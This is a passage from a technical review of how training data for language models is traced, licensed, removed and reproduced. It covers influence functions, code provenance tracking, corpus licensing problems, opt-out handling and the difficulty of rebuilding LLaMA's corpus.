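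The exact copies do seem to have mattered for the other 60% or more. The model could complete the rest without the text that an exact search would have found. The team searched the original data for text similar to a few of these passages, and found near-copies every time. When they deleted everything that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the proportion of passages that the new model could complete fell to about 1%. Many of the passages it could still complete were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and found that software licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the memorised texts. Such texts exist in so many slightly different versions that it makes little sense to look for a single source.

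Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained small models on garbled versions of a social media post, each with about half its tokens replaced at random. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then reproduce the post word for word, although each version contained only fragments of it. A dishonest developer could hide test questions in training data in the same way.

### Influence functions

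Influence functions are a way to estimate what would change if a document were missing, without training the model again. They start from gradients. A document's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, which describes how a small change in that parameter would change the model's error on the document. If a document and a reply have similar gradients, training on the document also makes the reply more likely. The influence of a document d on a reply r is

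g(r)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(d)

where g stands for the gradient and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the error curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to parameters that the rest of the training data holds firmly in place.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (2, 1) for the reply, (1, 2) for document A and (3, −5) for document B. Without the Hessian, A scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and B scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 5 = 1. If the curvature is 1 for the first parameter and 4 for the second, the second counts for a quarter as much, so A scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and B scores 6 − 1.25 = 4.75. A poor estimate of the Hessian can therefore put the wrong document first.

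For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has brought the error to a minimum. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely train neural networks that far.

Another obstacle is the compute needed to calculate a gradient for every document. *TiKMiX* (2025) reports that Anthropic applied influence functions to models with 50 billion parameters in 2023, but says that scoring individual examples in large-scale pretraining takes too much compute, and scores whole categories of data instead. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) scored all 365 million passages of the pretraining corpus C4 for a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, compresses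 each gradient to about 65,000 numbers and stores it for reuse. The index took up 87 terabytes, compared with about 1 terabyte for an infini-gram index of the same text. At the same rate per document, OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents would need about 750 terabytes.

Chang and colleagues gave the model 5,415 factual prompts and compared the passages that TrackStar and BM25 retrieved. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.687, against 0.338 for TrackStar. (This measure averages 1 for a correct passage in first place, ½ for second place, and so on.) They then gave the model one extra training step on each of the top ten passages. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and BM25's by 0.83. This test somewhat favours TrackStar, because its scores also estimate the effect of such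 a step, but the results suggest that passages that state a fact are often not the ones that affect the model most.

Some results make sense on reflection. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, an American professor. The model's answer may have been based on the Ethiopian name. Other results look like noise. For the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was a podcast about gaming.

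### Bigger models and accuracy

Since then, researchers have made the indexes much smaller. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) reduced an index for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from 1,639 to 81 gibibytes with a small loss of quality. They also built one for a 70-billion-parameter model. These indexes cover at most 3.8 million examples of post-training data, and they leave tests at the scale of pretraining to future work. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents a software library, with experiments on models of up to 110 billion parameters. The library can save gradients during an ordinary training run, so an auditor could work from them without having the model.

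Checking whether the scores are right is harder. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested four methods on a small model, GPT-2. They fine-tuned it 400 times on different parts of a dataset and measured how well each method's predictions correlated with the changes in the model's behaviour, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Method | What it works from | Correlation with real retraining |
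|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The entire training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Several saved copies of the model | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

TrackStar scales best to very large datasets, but it was the least accurate, partly because of heavy compression. In a similar test by Li and colleagues, its correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.26 when they let its index grow from 36 to 575 gibibytes. MAGIC is far more accurate, but it has to be run during training, so it can't be used on a model that someone else has already trained.

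MAGIC can still be useful for a short training run. Quirke and colleagues took a model whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, and fine-tuned it on related text. They used MAGIC to find the 10% of tokens that contributed most to the model's score on a biosecurity test. Retraining without these tokens raised the model's error on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for leaving out a random 10%. A developer could use such a method to find hazardous passages that a keyword filter would miss.

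Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on pretraining, using small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed all the sentences that should teach a model a particular fact or grammatical construction, trained a second model without them, and kept only the cases where the second model failed to learn it. They checked whether influence functions gave the highest scores to the removed sentences. For one grammatical construction, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences were of the kind removed. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names.

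That may partly reflect how models learn facts. The Wikipedia model correctly answered questions on roughly 660 of the facts in the test. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both names, along with many that mentioned only one, a new model trained on the remaining text still got about 400 of the 660 right. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice. Still, for many facts there may be no small set of documents that the model depended on.

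Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to unfair payments to authors or misplaced blame. Checking the scores by retraining requires a lot of compute even for small studies. It took about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study how models learn grammar.

### Tracing generated code

A coding model may reproduce somebody's function but rename the variables to suit the user's project. Suppose the training data contains this line:

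`for item in basket: total = total + item.price`

If the model writes "cost" instead of "total", the exact match breaks into shorter matches, such as `for item in basket:` and `+ item.price`, which may appear in thousands of files.

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, measured how much this matters. They took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code and replaced some of the repeated names with random characters. They then tried to find the originals with OLMoTrace and with their own system, HybridSourceTracker. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, out of 100:

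| Length of fragment in tokens | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 120 | 53.4 | 95.4 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace does better than HybridSourceTracker on the shortest fragments, which rarely contain a renamed variable, but falls far behind on fragments of 30 tokens (about four lines of code) or more. The comparison is not quite fair, because HybridSourceTracker's scores seem to come from a test in which only half of the fragments went through the renaming step. But raising the chance of replacing a name from 10% to 60% lowered HybridSourceTracker's average score by only four points, so the large gaps are probably real.

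HybridSourceTracker first uses a small model to turn the fragment into an embedding, and retrieves the 100 pieces of code with the most similar embeddings. It then ranks them with Winnowing, an older method for catching plagiarism. Winnowing removes spaces and comments, cuts the code into overlapping pieces of five characters and hashes each piece. It keeps the smallest of every four neighbouring hashes and compares the resulting sets by Jaccard similarity, much as MinHash does. Renaming a variable changes only the hashes of pieces that overlap the name, so most of the set stays the same. Winnowing did well on its own, scoring 84.2 at 60 tokens, but its search time grows in proportion to the size of the collection, a problem that the embeddings avoid.

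Gurioli and colleagues only extrapolated their search times to the billions of files in real training sets. They also tested altered fragments of human code, but a model might reorder or rewrite statements as well as rename variables. They state that a match doesn't establish that the model memorised the code or that anybody plagiarised it.

Once the system finds a match, stored metadata can lead to the author. The test code came from The Stack v2, a dataset drawn from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. Each file has an identifier computed from its content, along with its repository's name, the dates of changes and any licences a scanner detected. Users can follow the identifier to the file's history and the people who wrote it. But if hundreds of projects have copied the same function, the best match may be one of the copies, under a licence the original author never chose.

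## How are a document's source and licence established, and how is it removed?

A copied function that carries somebody else's licence is one case of "license laundering", the term that Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) use in *The Common Pile v0.1* for redistributing a copyrighted work under a licence that the owner never gave. A licence is the copyright owner's statement of what other people may do with a work, so it means little if it comes from anyone else. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues built an 8-terabyte corpus from works that are in the public domain or have open licences, which let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose. They left out sources if they weren't confident that the licences came from the copyright holders, including OpenAlex, a large catalogue of scientific papers, and YouTube-Commons, a collection of video transcripts.

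### Why licences and documents don't match up

Many corpora have a licence of their own. Dolma and FineWeb, for example, use ODC-By, which covers the collection but not the documents in it, so a blog post in Dolma still belongs to the blogger. Baack and colleagues report that many people nevertheless believe Dolma is openly licensed.

A single web page can also mix licences, because its article, photographs and readers' comments may have different owners. Software can easily find a link to a Creative Commons licence (one of a standard set of public licences) in the page's HTML, but Baack and colleagues say that no automated method can tell which part of the page the licence covers. Software can therefore classify an ordinary copyrighted article as openly licensed when only a photograph in it is. A scientific paper can also have different licences for its abstract and its full text. On the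 preprint server arXiv, anyone may reuse any abstract, but only about 15% of the papers have a full-text licence that the Common Pile accepts.

Public-domain status depends on the country. A. A. Milne published *Winnie-the-Pooh* in 1926 and died in 1956. The book entered the public domain in the United States in 2022 because its American copyright lasted 95 years from publication. British copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death, so the book is protected in Britain until the end of 2026.

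American books published between 1929 and the early 1960s are harder still, because their copyright lapsed unless the owner renewed it. The renewal records are full of scanning errors and inconsistent numbers. Baack and colleagues describe an attempt by EleutherAI to match them to the original registrations, using a language model to read the messier entries. In a test, the model got 96.58% of titles and 97.20% of registration numbers right. EleutherAI assumed that a book would wrongly count as public domain only if both were wrong, so it multiplied the two error rates and estimated about 380 such mistakes among 424,059 books. That calculation treats the errors as independent, but a badly scanned form could easily cause both. If they always occurred together, the number would be nearly 12,000.

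Baack and colleagues recommend storing each permission with the evidence for it, including the URL, the crawl date and the method used to decide. This also makes the record easier to update. For example, software can work out from Milne's year of death that the British copyright expires on 1 January 2027, but if the corpus stores only the label "in copyright", somebody has to research the book again.

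### How often dataset licences are missing or wrong

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, checks the licences of AI datasets by hand. Its members trace each dataset through code repositories, websites and papers to its original sources. Their first audit, in 2023, covered 1,858 text datasets. They reported that popular hosting sites omitted more than 70% of licences and had error rates above 50%.

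*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to more text datasets and to speech and video. It also recorded the terms attached to each dataset's sources, such as a website's rules or the conditions for using a chatbot's output. "Content" in the table means tokens of text or hours of speech and video.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
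|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets examined | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Datasets with no stated licence | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| Content under a non-commercial licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Content with a non-commercial restriction on a source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Content whose licence conflicts with a source's terms | 79% | 55% | 65% |

A developer who checked only the dataset licences would therefore miss most of the restrictions. A restriction on one source counts against the whole dataset, so the 99.8% figure doesn't mean that nearly every sentence is restricted. The text datasets are for post-training, so the results don't describe pretraining corpora. Many of these post-training datasets include text generated by models from OpenAI and others, whose terms forbid using it to build competing models.

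YouTube supplies about 70% of the hours of speech data and about the same share of video. Its users can upload videos under a Creative Commons licence, which permits reuse, but its terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site and download those videos in bulk. Longpre and colleagues leave open whether courts would enforce such terms. The question also matters for the Common Pile, which contains transcripts of over 1.1 million YouTube videos.

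Developers can also miss text they are free to use when it is part of a collection. When Longpre and colleagues judged each text dataset separately instead of by its collection, they found 60% more datasets with licences that allow commercial use. Most collections don't list the licences of their parts, so a cautious developer may reject every dataset in them.

Brandizzi and colleagues also had difficulty establishing licences for the 75 curated datasets they chose for OpenGPT-X. Many datasets had no licence on their official websites, and the team never determined a licence for some. They classed 52% of the licences as permissive and 44% as restrictive. A third of the restrictive group were datasets compiled from several sources, which they classified under the strictest licence involved. The 44% is puzzling because the project's selection rules excluded datasets whose licences didn't allow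 commercial use. Brandizzi and colleagues warn that a single restrictive dataset can limit how a developer may license everything derived from it, including a trained model.

### Three ways to record rights

The Common Pile, Common Corpus (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) and MixtureVitae (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) are three recent corpora that start from text with known rights in an attempt to avoid these problems.

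| | Common Pile | Common Corpus | MixtureVitae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 7.6 terabytes, mainly English | 2 trillion tokens, many languages | 211 billion tokens |
| Where the rights are recorded | With each document | With each document, with some gaps | By source, in three risk tiers |
| Main checks | Hand-picked sources and manual review of websites | Library and catalogue records, and rules based on age | Lists of approved websites and keyword searches |
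| Text written by AI | Avoided | Repairs to badly scanned pages | Included on purpose |

Kandpal and colleagues did the most checking by hand. For web text, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers. They knew many matches would be false, so they inspected the 1,000 websites with the most text and kept only those where the licence covered everything on the site. For YouTube, they picked over 2,000 channels that publish their own material. They acknowledge some errors will remain. For instance, a public-domain government report may quote a copyrighted book, and owners may have changed their licences since the team collected the data in late 2024.

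Each document's record in Common Corpus has fields for its licence, identifier, date and title. Langlais and colleagues write that they include licence information for "the vast majority of the corpus", while Kandpal and colleagues criticise the corpus for not keeping full information for every source. About 10 billion tokens are labelled only "Open license", so a user can't tell whether they must credit the author. Another 192 billion tokens come from papers that Langlais and colleagues selected by their licences in OpenAlex, the catalogue that Kandpal and colleagues rejected as inaccurate.

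More than half of Common Corpus is labelled as public domain. Where Langlais and colleagues couldn't rely on a library's assurance, they applied their own rules. For most works, the author must have died at least 70 years ago, and the team looked up dates of death in Wikidata, a public database. Works by American authors must have been published at least 95 years ago. Works by unknown authors must date from before 1884, which allows for 70 years of life after publication and then 70 years of copyright, counting back from 2024. This last rule is cautious, but it could mislabel a work whose author lived more than 70 years after publishing it.

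Langlais and colleagues describe an American newspaper collection with issues up to 1963 and a European one with issues up to 1990. The later issues don't meet any of the team's age rules, so their public-domain label depends on the judgement of the libraries that supplied them. The libraries may well be right, since many American publishers never renewed their copyrights, but the licence field doesn't show what kind of evidence supports the label.

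Nguyen and colleagues sort MixtureVitae's sources by legal risk. The safest tier contains works that are explicitly openly licensed or in the public domain, and AI-written text if both the model and its starting material had permissive licences. The middle tier is mostly code from The Stack, a large collection from public repositories. The people who built The Stack looked for a permissive licence file at the top level of each repository, so they could miss a library inside it that someone else had written under different terms. The last tier contains government and similar public-interest material. About 11 billion of its tokens come from governments other than the US federal government and may have no licence. Nguyen and colleagues argue that using this text is fair use under American law, partly because governments publish it for the public and don't usually sell it.

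The tiers let a company that rejects the fair-use argument leave out the government material and keep the rest, but they don't help it find individual mislabelled pages. Nguyen and colleagues found some of their web text by searching for phrases such as "CC-BY-SA" and excluding pages with phrases such as "all rights reserved". Kandpal and colleagues had found that such searches need manual checking, because a licence on a page may apply to only one picture.

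### Models trained on these corpora

Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens from the Common Pile. It beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks, although those models were trained on unlicensed text. It did well on scientific knowledge and code but worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, possibly because the Common Pile has little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sports.

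Langlais and colleagues trained smaller models and describe them as comparable to others of their size. Their 350-million-parameter model scored highest of four on a multilingual grammar test. It came last on two other tests, which ask for the right ending to a story or the right cause of an event, scoring 51% and 53% where guessing would score 50%.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the corpora more directly by training the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens from each. The table shows the share of problems each model solved in two tests. DCLM is a strong web corpus whose compilers did not select text by licence.

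| Training text | School maths (GSM8K) | Short Python programs (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | 53% | 38% |
| Common Pile, filtered for training | 6% | 22% |
| Common Corpus | 2% | 5% |
| DCLM | 2% | 1% |

MixtureVitae's lead has little to do with licences. In a shorter experiment, removing its instruction and maths data, much of it written by AI, lowered the maths score from 47% to 3%. The corpus also includes the practice questions published with GSM8K. Nguyen and colleagues checked for leaked test questions and found that removing them did not lower the scores much. But a model trained on the same kind of question still has an advantage over one trained on ordinary web pages.

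The average over ten general tests is a fairer comparison. MixtureVitae beat the other two openly licensed corpora on this average and came close to DCLM, while another web corpus, Nemotron-CC-HQ, did best. Developers can therefore train decent small models without relying on unlicensed web text. None of these experiments tested a large model, and Langlais and colleagues say their 2 trillion tokens are too few to train one.

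### Finding a rights holder's documents

When a publisher asks for its articles to be removed from a corpus, the curators can find everything from its website by searching the documents' URLs, if each document has one. This search will miss copies on other sites, including any that deduplication kept in place of the original. To find those, the curators can hash the publisher's own files and look for matches, or use MinHash to look for near-copies.

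A novelist may have a harder time, because her book could have come from a library or a file-sharing site. In Common Corpus, she could search by title. The `creator` field holds the institution that published, collected or curated the text, so searching it for her name would probably find nothing even if the corpus contained all her books.

The curators also need to know that the person asking has the right to request a document's removal. The Stack's opt-out process relies on GitHub accounts for this. Programmers can use a search tool to see whether the dataset includes their repositories, then use the account that owns them to request removal. This works well for code that is only in its author's repository, but the author's account gives no control over copies in other people's repositories. Most web pages have no comparable account to identify their authors.

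### Applying today's opt-outs to old crawls

A website's robots.txt file lists the pages that its owner asks crawlers not to visit. Crawlers read the file when they visit, so a site that started blocking them in 2024 may still have thousands of pages in a snapshot from 2016. The developers of Apertus, an open language model released by Swiss institutions in 2025, applied such requests retroactively by using newer robots.txt files to remove pages from older crawls. They could do this only because each crawled page still had its URL.

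A corpus can lose a lot of text this way, depending on which objections its curators accept. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 5% of C4 came from sources that had since blocked crawling completely, and that 45% came from websites whose terms of service restricted it. The best-maintained sources were disproportionately likely to have blocked crawling.

Robots.txt is also a crude way to express a wish about AI training. It belongs to whoever runs the website, so a writer who posts on somebody else's platform can't change it. A domain's new owner may have a file that removes pages the previous owner was happy to share. Baack and colleagues point out that the file controls who may crawl a site but not what they may do with the text. Many owners who object to AI companies therefore block Common Crawl, and researchers who use the archive for other purposes lose the pages too. Baack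 and colleagues call for more detailed signals that travel with the content. One candidate is the International Standard Content Code, an identifier computed from the work itself, which could help recognise the work at a different address.

### Books3 and the case for a fixed corpus

Books3, the collection of pirated books in the Pile, had no way to handle individual removal requests. In August 2023, Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, forced the original dataset offline with a takedown notice under American copyright law. This removed the whole collection from its host, including any books whose authors might not have objected. The Pile itself has also been the target of takedowns. People who had already downloaded the files could keep them, and Baack and colleagues note that old versions of withdrawn datasets often remain online.

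Langlais and colleagues regret that such removals make earlier experiments impossible to replicate and cause small research groups to lose work they have paid for. A takedown also removed MATH, a popular set of competition problems for testing models, from Hugging Face. Researchers need the same questions to compare a new model with published scores.

EleutherAI wants researchers to train different models on one standard corpus for years, so that differences in the data can't explain differences between the models. That doesn't work if documents are removed every month. But if the corpus could never change, people couldn't have their writing removed, even if someone else had added it without asking them.

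Numbered versions are the simplest compromise. The curators remove documents in a new release, ask everyone to switch to it, and require papers to state which version they used. Baack and colleagues recommend this, but the curators must still decide whether to keep the old version online. Anybody can download the removed documents while it is available, but once it is gone, nobody can exactly repeat an experiment that used it.

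A published removal list identifies the documents that the curators have deleted, so users can delete the same documents from their own copies and measure the change. If the list contains 2,000 documents out of 500 million, a researcher can reasonably expect a model trained on the new version to score about the same as one trained on the old version. However, an engineer investigating one strange answer might still need one of the missing documents. The list can also do harm, as LAION recognised, because anyone with an old copy can use it to find exactly what other people wanted removed. This could be dangerous if a listed page contains somebody's home address, though it hardly matters for a published novel.

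Curators can also keep the original in a gated archive, open only to approved researchers. Baack and colleagues mention projects that restrict access at the request of the people in the data, though these tend to be small, personal collections, such as recordings of living singers. An archive protects privacy better than a public download and lets later auditors check old results. If a copyright owner wants every copy deleted, the archive would need the owner's consent or a legal exception to keep the text. If the text must be deleted, the curators could still keep its identifier, source and hash. Anyone with a copy could then show that the corpus had once contained it.

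### Models that have already trained on the text

Removing a document from a corpus does not change a model already trained on it. Training on the document made small changes to parameters that other documents also changed, so the model has no separate entry for it to delete. The direct remedy is to train a new model without the document, which is very expensive for a large model. Retraining experiments by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that even this may not be enough if the corpus still contains near-copies.

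A developer can also withdraw the model. GEITje's developer took the Dutch language model offline to avoid a legal dispute, after complaints about its Dutch training corpus. People had already downloaded copies, which the developer couldn't take back.

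## Why can a corpus not be rebuilt from its published description?

A corpus can be unavailable because its makers never released it, even if none of its documents have been withdrawn. In 2023 Weber and colleagues tried to recreate one such corpus, the training data of Meta's LLaMA models, and called the result RedPajama-V1. They worked from a fairly good description in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), which names seven sources, all publicly available, and reports how much of the training text came from each. But it gives each source only about a paragraph, and the paragraph on Common Crawl, which supplied 67% of the training text, is three sentences long.

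### Guessing LLaMA's recipe

Those three sentences give the order of the steps. Meta's team ran five snapshots from 2017 to 2020 through the CCNet software, which removed repeated lines, pages in other languages and low-quality text. The team then trained a classifier to tell pages that Wikipedia cites from random pages, and discarded the pages that it didn't class as the cited kind. Weber and colleagues had to fill in the details, for Common Crawl and for the other sources:

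| Source | What Meta left open | What Weber and colleagues chose |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Which five snapshots | One from each year from 2019 to 2023 |
| Common Crawl | CCNet's quality cut-off | Keep the head and middle bands, drop the tail |
| Common Crawl | The classifier's design and training data | A fastText model that looks at single words, with 300,000 training pages |
| Common Crawl | The classifier's cut-off | 0.25 |
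| GitHub | The limits on line length and on the share of letters and digits | Drop files with a line over 1,000 characters, an average line over 100, or under 25% letters and digits, among other rules |
| Wikipedia | The exact copy, from June to August 2022 | The copy of 20 March 2023 |
| Books | How to find books that overlap by more than 90% | SimHash, another method for finding near-copies |

Common Crawl published about 45 snapshots between 2017 and 2020, so Meta's five could be any of more than a million sets. Weber and colleagues didn't try to find the right set. Three of their snapshots date from 2021 or later, so they include pages written after Meta's newest snapshot. They also write that they took the first snapshot of each year, but their 2019 snapshot is labelled 2019-30, for the 30th week, so anyone who followed the sentence instead of the labels would download the wrong files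 for that year.

They chose the cut-off of 0.25 to make their Common Crawl text about as large as LLaMA's, but two corpora of the same size can contain different pages. If two classifiers each kept 250 of the same 1,000 pages and judged them independently, only about 63 pages would be in both sets. Two classifiers with the same purpose should agree more often than that, but nobody outside Meta can measure how often.

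The finished corpus has 1.2 trillion tokens. Touvron and colleagues reported each source's share of the 1.4 trillion training tokens and how many passes the model made over that source, so we can estimate each source's size. GitHub, for example, supplied 4.5% of the training tokens, or 63 billion, in 0.64 of a pass, which implies that the full GitHub source had about 98 billion tokens.

| Source | LLaMA, implied (billion tokens) | RedPajama-V1 (billion tokens) |
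|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 853 | 878 |
| C4 | 198 | 175 |
| GitHub | 98 | 59 |
| arXiv | 33 | 28 |
| Books | 28 | 26 |
| Stack Exchange | 27 | 20 |
| Wikipedia | 26 | 24 |

Both teams took C4 ready-made, so the 12% difference in its token counts probably comes from their different tokenisers. GitHub's 40% shortfall looks too large for tokenisers to explain, even though they vary more on code than on prose, so the guessed code filters were probably stricter than Meta's. Weber and colleagues later withdrew Books3 over copyright, so the book data has also changed.

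In their Dolma paper, Soldaini and colleagues point out a gap in the same description that Weber and colleagues don't list. The description reports no language identification for the GitHub, book, arXiv and Stack Exchange text, so someone rebuilding the corpus can't tell whether to keep a French novel, for example.

*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) found another gap in LLaMA's published description by examining the model's tokeniser. Meta built the tokeniser's vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of symbols in a body of text, so the order of the joins contains clues about that text. The paper estimates that the text was 23.1% books and 11.3% web pages, whereas the model's training mix was 4.5% books and 82% web pages. Meta probably built the tokeniser from a separate blend of text, which Touvron and colleagues don't describe.

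### Why the model's scores don't settle it

Weber and colleagues trained models on RedPajama-V1 using Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 3 to 5 points higher than older open models of similar size on HELM, a collection of language tests, but it had also trained on about twice as many tokens or more.

Weber and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about a trillion tokens of the rebuilt data, roughly as many as Meta used for LLaMA-7B, its smallest LLaMA model. Their model averaged 43.1 on the 16 HELM tests, 4.1 points behind LLaMA-7B. Two tests of ranking search results account for 1.7 points of that gap. On a second set of eight tests, both models averaged 68.8, although LLaMA-7B scored higher on six of them. The tie depends on a set of easy science questions on which Weber and colleagues measured 52.5% for LLaMA-7B,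 while Touvron and colleagues at Meta had reported 72.8%. With Meta's figure, LLaMA-7B would lead by about 2.5 points on average.

The models differed in how they were trained as well as in their data. Summit's chips were too old for bf16, the number format that developers now normally use to keep training stable. Weber and colleagues had to use FP16, which covers a narrower range of values, and a lower learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Their learning rate peaked at 0.00012, compared with 0.0003 for LLaMA-7B. They also reduced it linearly during training, whereas Meta used a cosine curve. Any of these differences could make a model worse even if it were trained on identical text.

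Weber and colleagues attribute the 4.1-point difference to both the training settings and the mismatched data. This is plausible, but their experiment can't show how much each contributed. That would require training the same model with the same settings on each corpus, and only Meta has the original.

### Changing only the text extractor

Even somebody who knew which five snapshots Meta used would need the right software. To measure how much a single step matters, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the filtering and deduplication steps of *DataComp-LM* three times on the same raw web pages, changing only the program that extracts text from the HTML.

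| Extractor | Tokens kept | Combined score on language tasks | Correct answers about tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 193 billion | 42.6 | 11.9% |
| trafilatura | 135 billion | 41.9 | 3.7% |
| jusText | 124 billion | 41.2 | 1.6% |

Of the pages that survived at least one run, 61% survived only one. The filters had received different text for the same page in each run. For example, jusText looks for ordinary sentences and usually drops tables, while resiliparse keeps them with spaces between the cells.

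Part of the 61% might not be real disagreement, because each run removed near-copies separately and may have kept a different copy of the same article. Li and colleagues checked by pooling the three results and deduplicating again. The pool lost only 7–8% of its tokens, so most of the disagreement is real.

The scores on general language tasks are too close to show which extractor is better. In repeated runs with a smaller model, resiliparse averaged 28.3 and trafilatura 28.6, and each varied by up to a point. *DataComp-LM* had also found the two about equally good, and Gan and colleagues note that resiliparse was about eight times as fast, which made it a sensible choice for training a model. But because the extractors score so similarly, two teams can start from the same crawl, get the same benchmark score and have mostly different pages.

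The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which pages with tables made up a fifth of the training text. The choice of extractor made a large difference there. A model trained on a rebuilt corpus could therefore pass every general test and still be much worse with tables.

A small cleaning step can also change which documents end up in a corpus. *Fine PT-PT Web* describes a test on one collection in which short lines and repeated lines were removed from each page before the quality filters ran. This raised the number of documents that passed by 19%, from 9.19 million to 10.94 million, because the filters had been rejecting good articles due to the menus around them. The paper defines a short line as having fewer than 10 letters in one place and fewer than 10 characters in another. A timetable entry such as "12:45 – 13:30" has 13 characters and no letters, so only the first definition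 would remove it.

### Classifiers and blocklists

Touvron and colleagues state that they removed non-English pages with a fastText classifier, but give neither its version nor its cut-off. For Dolma 3, Ai2 names the exact classifier file, lid.176, which anyone can download. The Portuguese team required a score of at least 0.799 from the GlotLID classifier, a threshold specific to one version.

Gan and colleagues checked the language of the text in CORTEX, their Chinese-language corpus, in three ways. The first two checks use public tools, but the third uses the project's own quality scorer, which gives low marks to text in the wrong language. Nobody can repeat the language filtering without the scorer's weights, the numbers set during its training.

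LLaMA's Wikipedia classifier also can't be reproduced exactly, because its weights were not published. A description of the training data is a poor substitute, because half of the examples were chosen at random and would be different if someone retrained the classifier. Ai2 describes the training data of its quality classifier in some detail, including the 30-gigabyte sample of ordinary web text it used as negative examples. It also published the weights, which is more useful because others can run the classifier without having to draw the same sample.

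Blocklists change over time. Weber and colleagues used a French university's list for RedPajama-V2, and its maintainers keep updating it, so a link to it leads to a different list each year. Ai2 writes that it removed spam and adult sites using "an expanded blocklist", a phrase that doesn't identify the sites on it.

### Shards and surviving copies

When a team deduplicates a corpus in shards, the result depends on how it divided the files among them. If three near-copies of an article are in one shard, one survives, but if one of them is in another shard, two survive. To rebuild Dolma 3 exactly, a team would therefore need to know which pages were in each of the 32 shards Ai2 used to find near-copies, and in each of the 57 it used to find repeated passages. CCNet also works in shards, and Touvron and colleagues don't mention how they divided the LLaMA data.

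The number of shards often depends on the hardware, as it did for Öhman and colleagues. A team with larger machines would probably split the Nordic Pile's English text into fewer shards and so remove more near-copies. The hash functions in MinHash also add some randomness, since a pair of documents near the threshold may match under one set of functions but not another.

Teams also differ in which copy they keep. Ai2 keeps the most recently crawled one. Gan and colleagues sort their files alphabetically and keep the first copy, so renaming the files could change which copy they keep. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* picks a copy at random by default.

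In CORTEX, the choice of which copy to keep mostly affects the stored address and date, because the copies are identical after normalisation. Near-copies, however, can differ in substance. If a newspaper corrects an error in a story, Ai2's rule favours the corrected version, while a rule that kept the oldest copy would keep the error.

### Sources that no longer respond

All this assumes that the raw material is still available. Common Crawl keeps archived snapshots, but the documents behind a list of links often disappear. *SciLaD* (Foppiano, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of scientific papers built from a catalogue of open-access PDFs dated 14 June 2023. Of the 37.5 million document links, 5.8 million (15%) failed to produce a PDF, for example because the address was incomplete or led to a landing page. Someone who starts from the same catalogue next year will lose a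 different set of papers. The paper describes the dataset as reproducible, and its open-source tools help, but other people can get the same papers only from a saved copy.

### The Nordic Pile's exceptions

Practice can depart from even a careful description. In the Nordic Pile, not all of the data went through the seven steps in order. Familjeliv, a forum added after deduplication, makes up 2.4% of the corpus by size. Öhman and colleagues had scraped it themselves and argue that it was unlikely to overlap with other sources, which seems reasonable.

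The other exception in their appendix is OPUS, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. They cleaned and deduplicated it separately, then put the sentences into templates to make training examples. It contributed 126 million documents, which is 19% of the total but only 5% of the text. Anyone who ran all the data through the seven steps in order would process those documents incorrectly.

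More exceptions appear elsewhere in the paper. The table of filter settings has eight special cases, such as treating academic articles as books. According to the results section, the source code was not deduplicated. The appendix doesn't describe the extra filtering that Öhman and colleagues did after errors in tokenisation and training. None of this suggests bad faith. They had to fix problems as they found them, and most readers would not want every fix in the main text.

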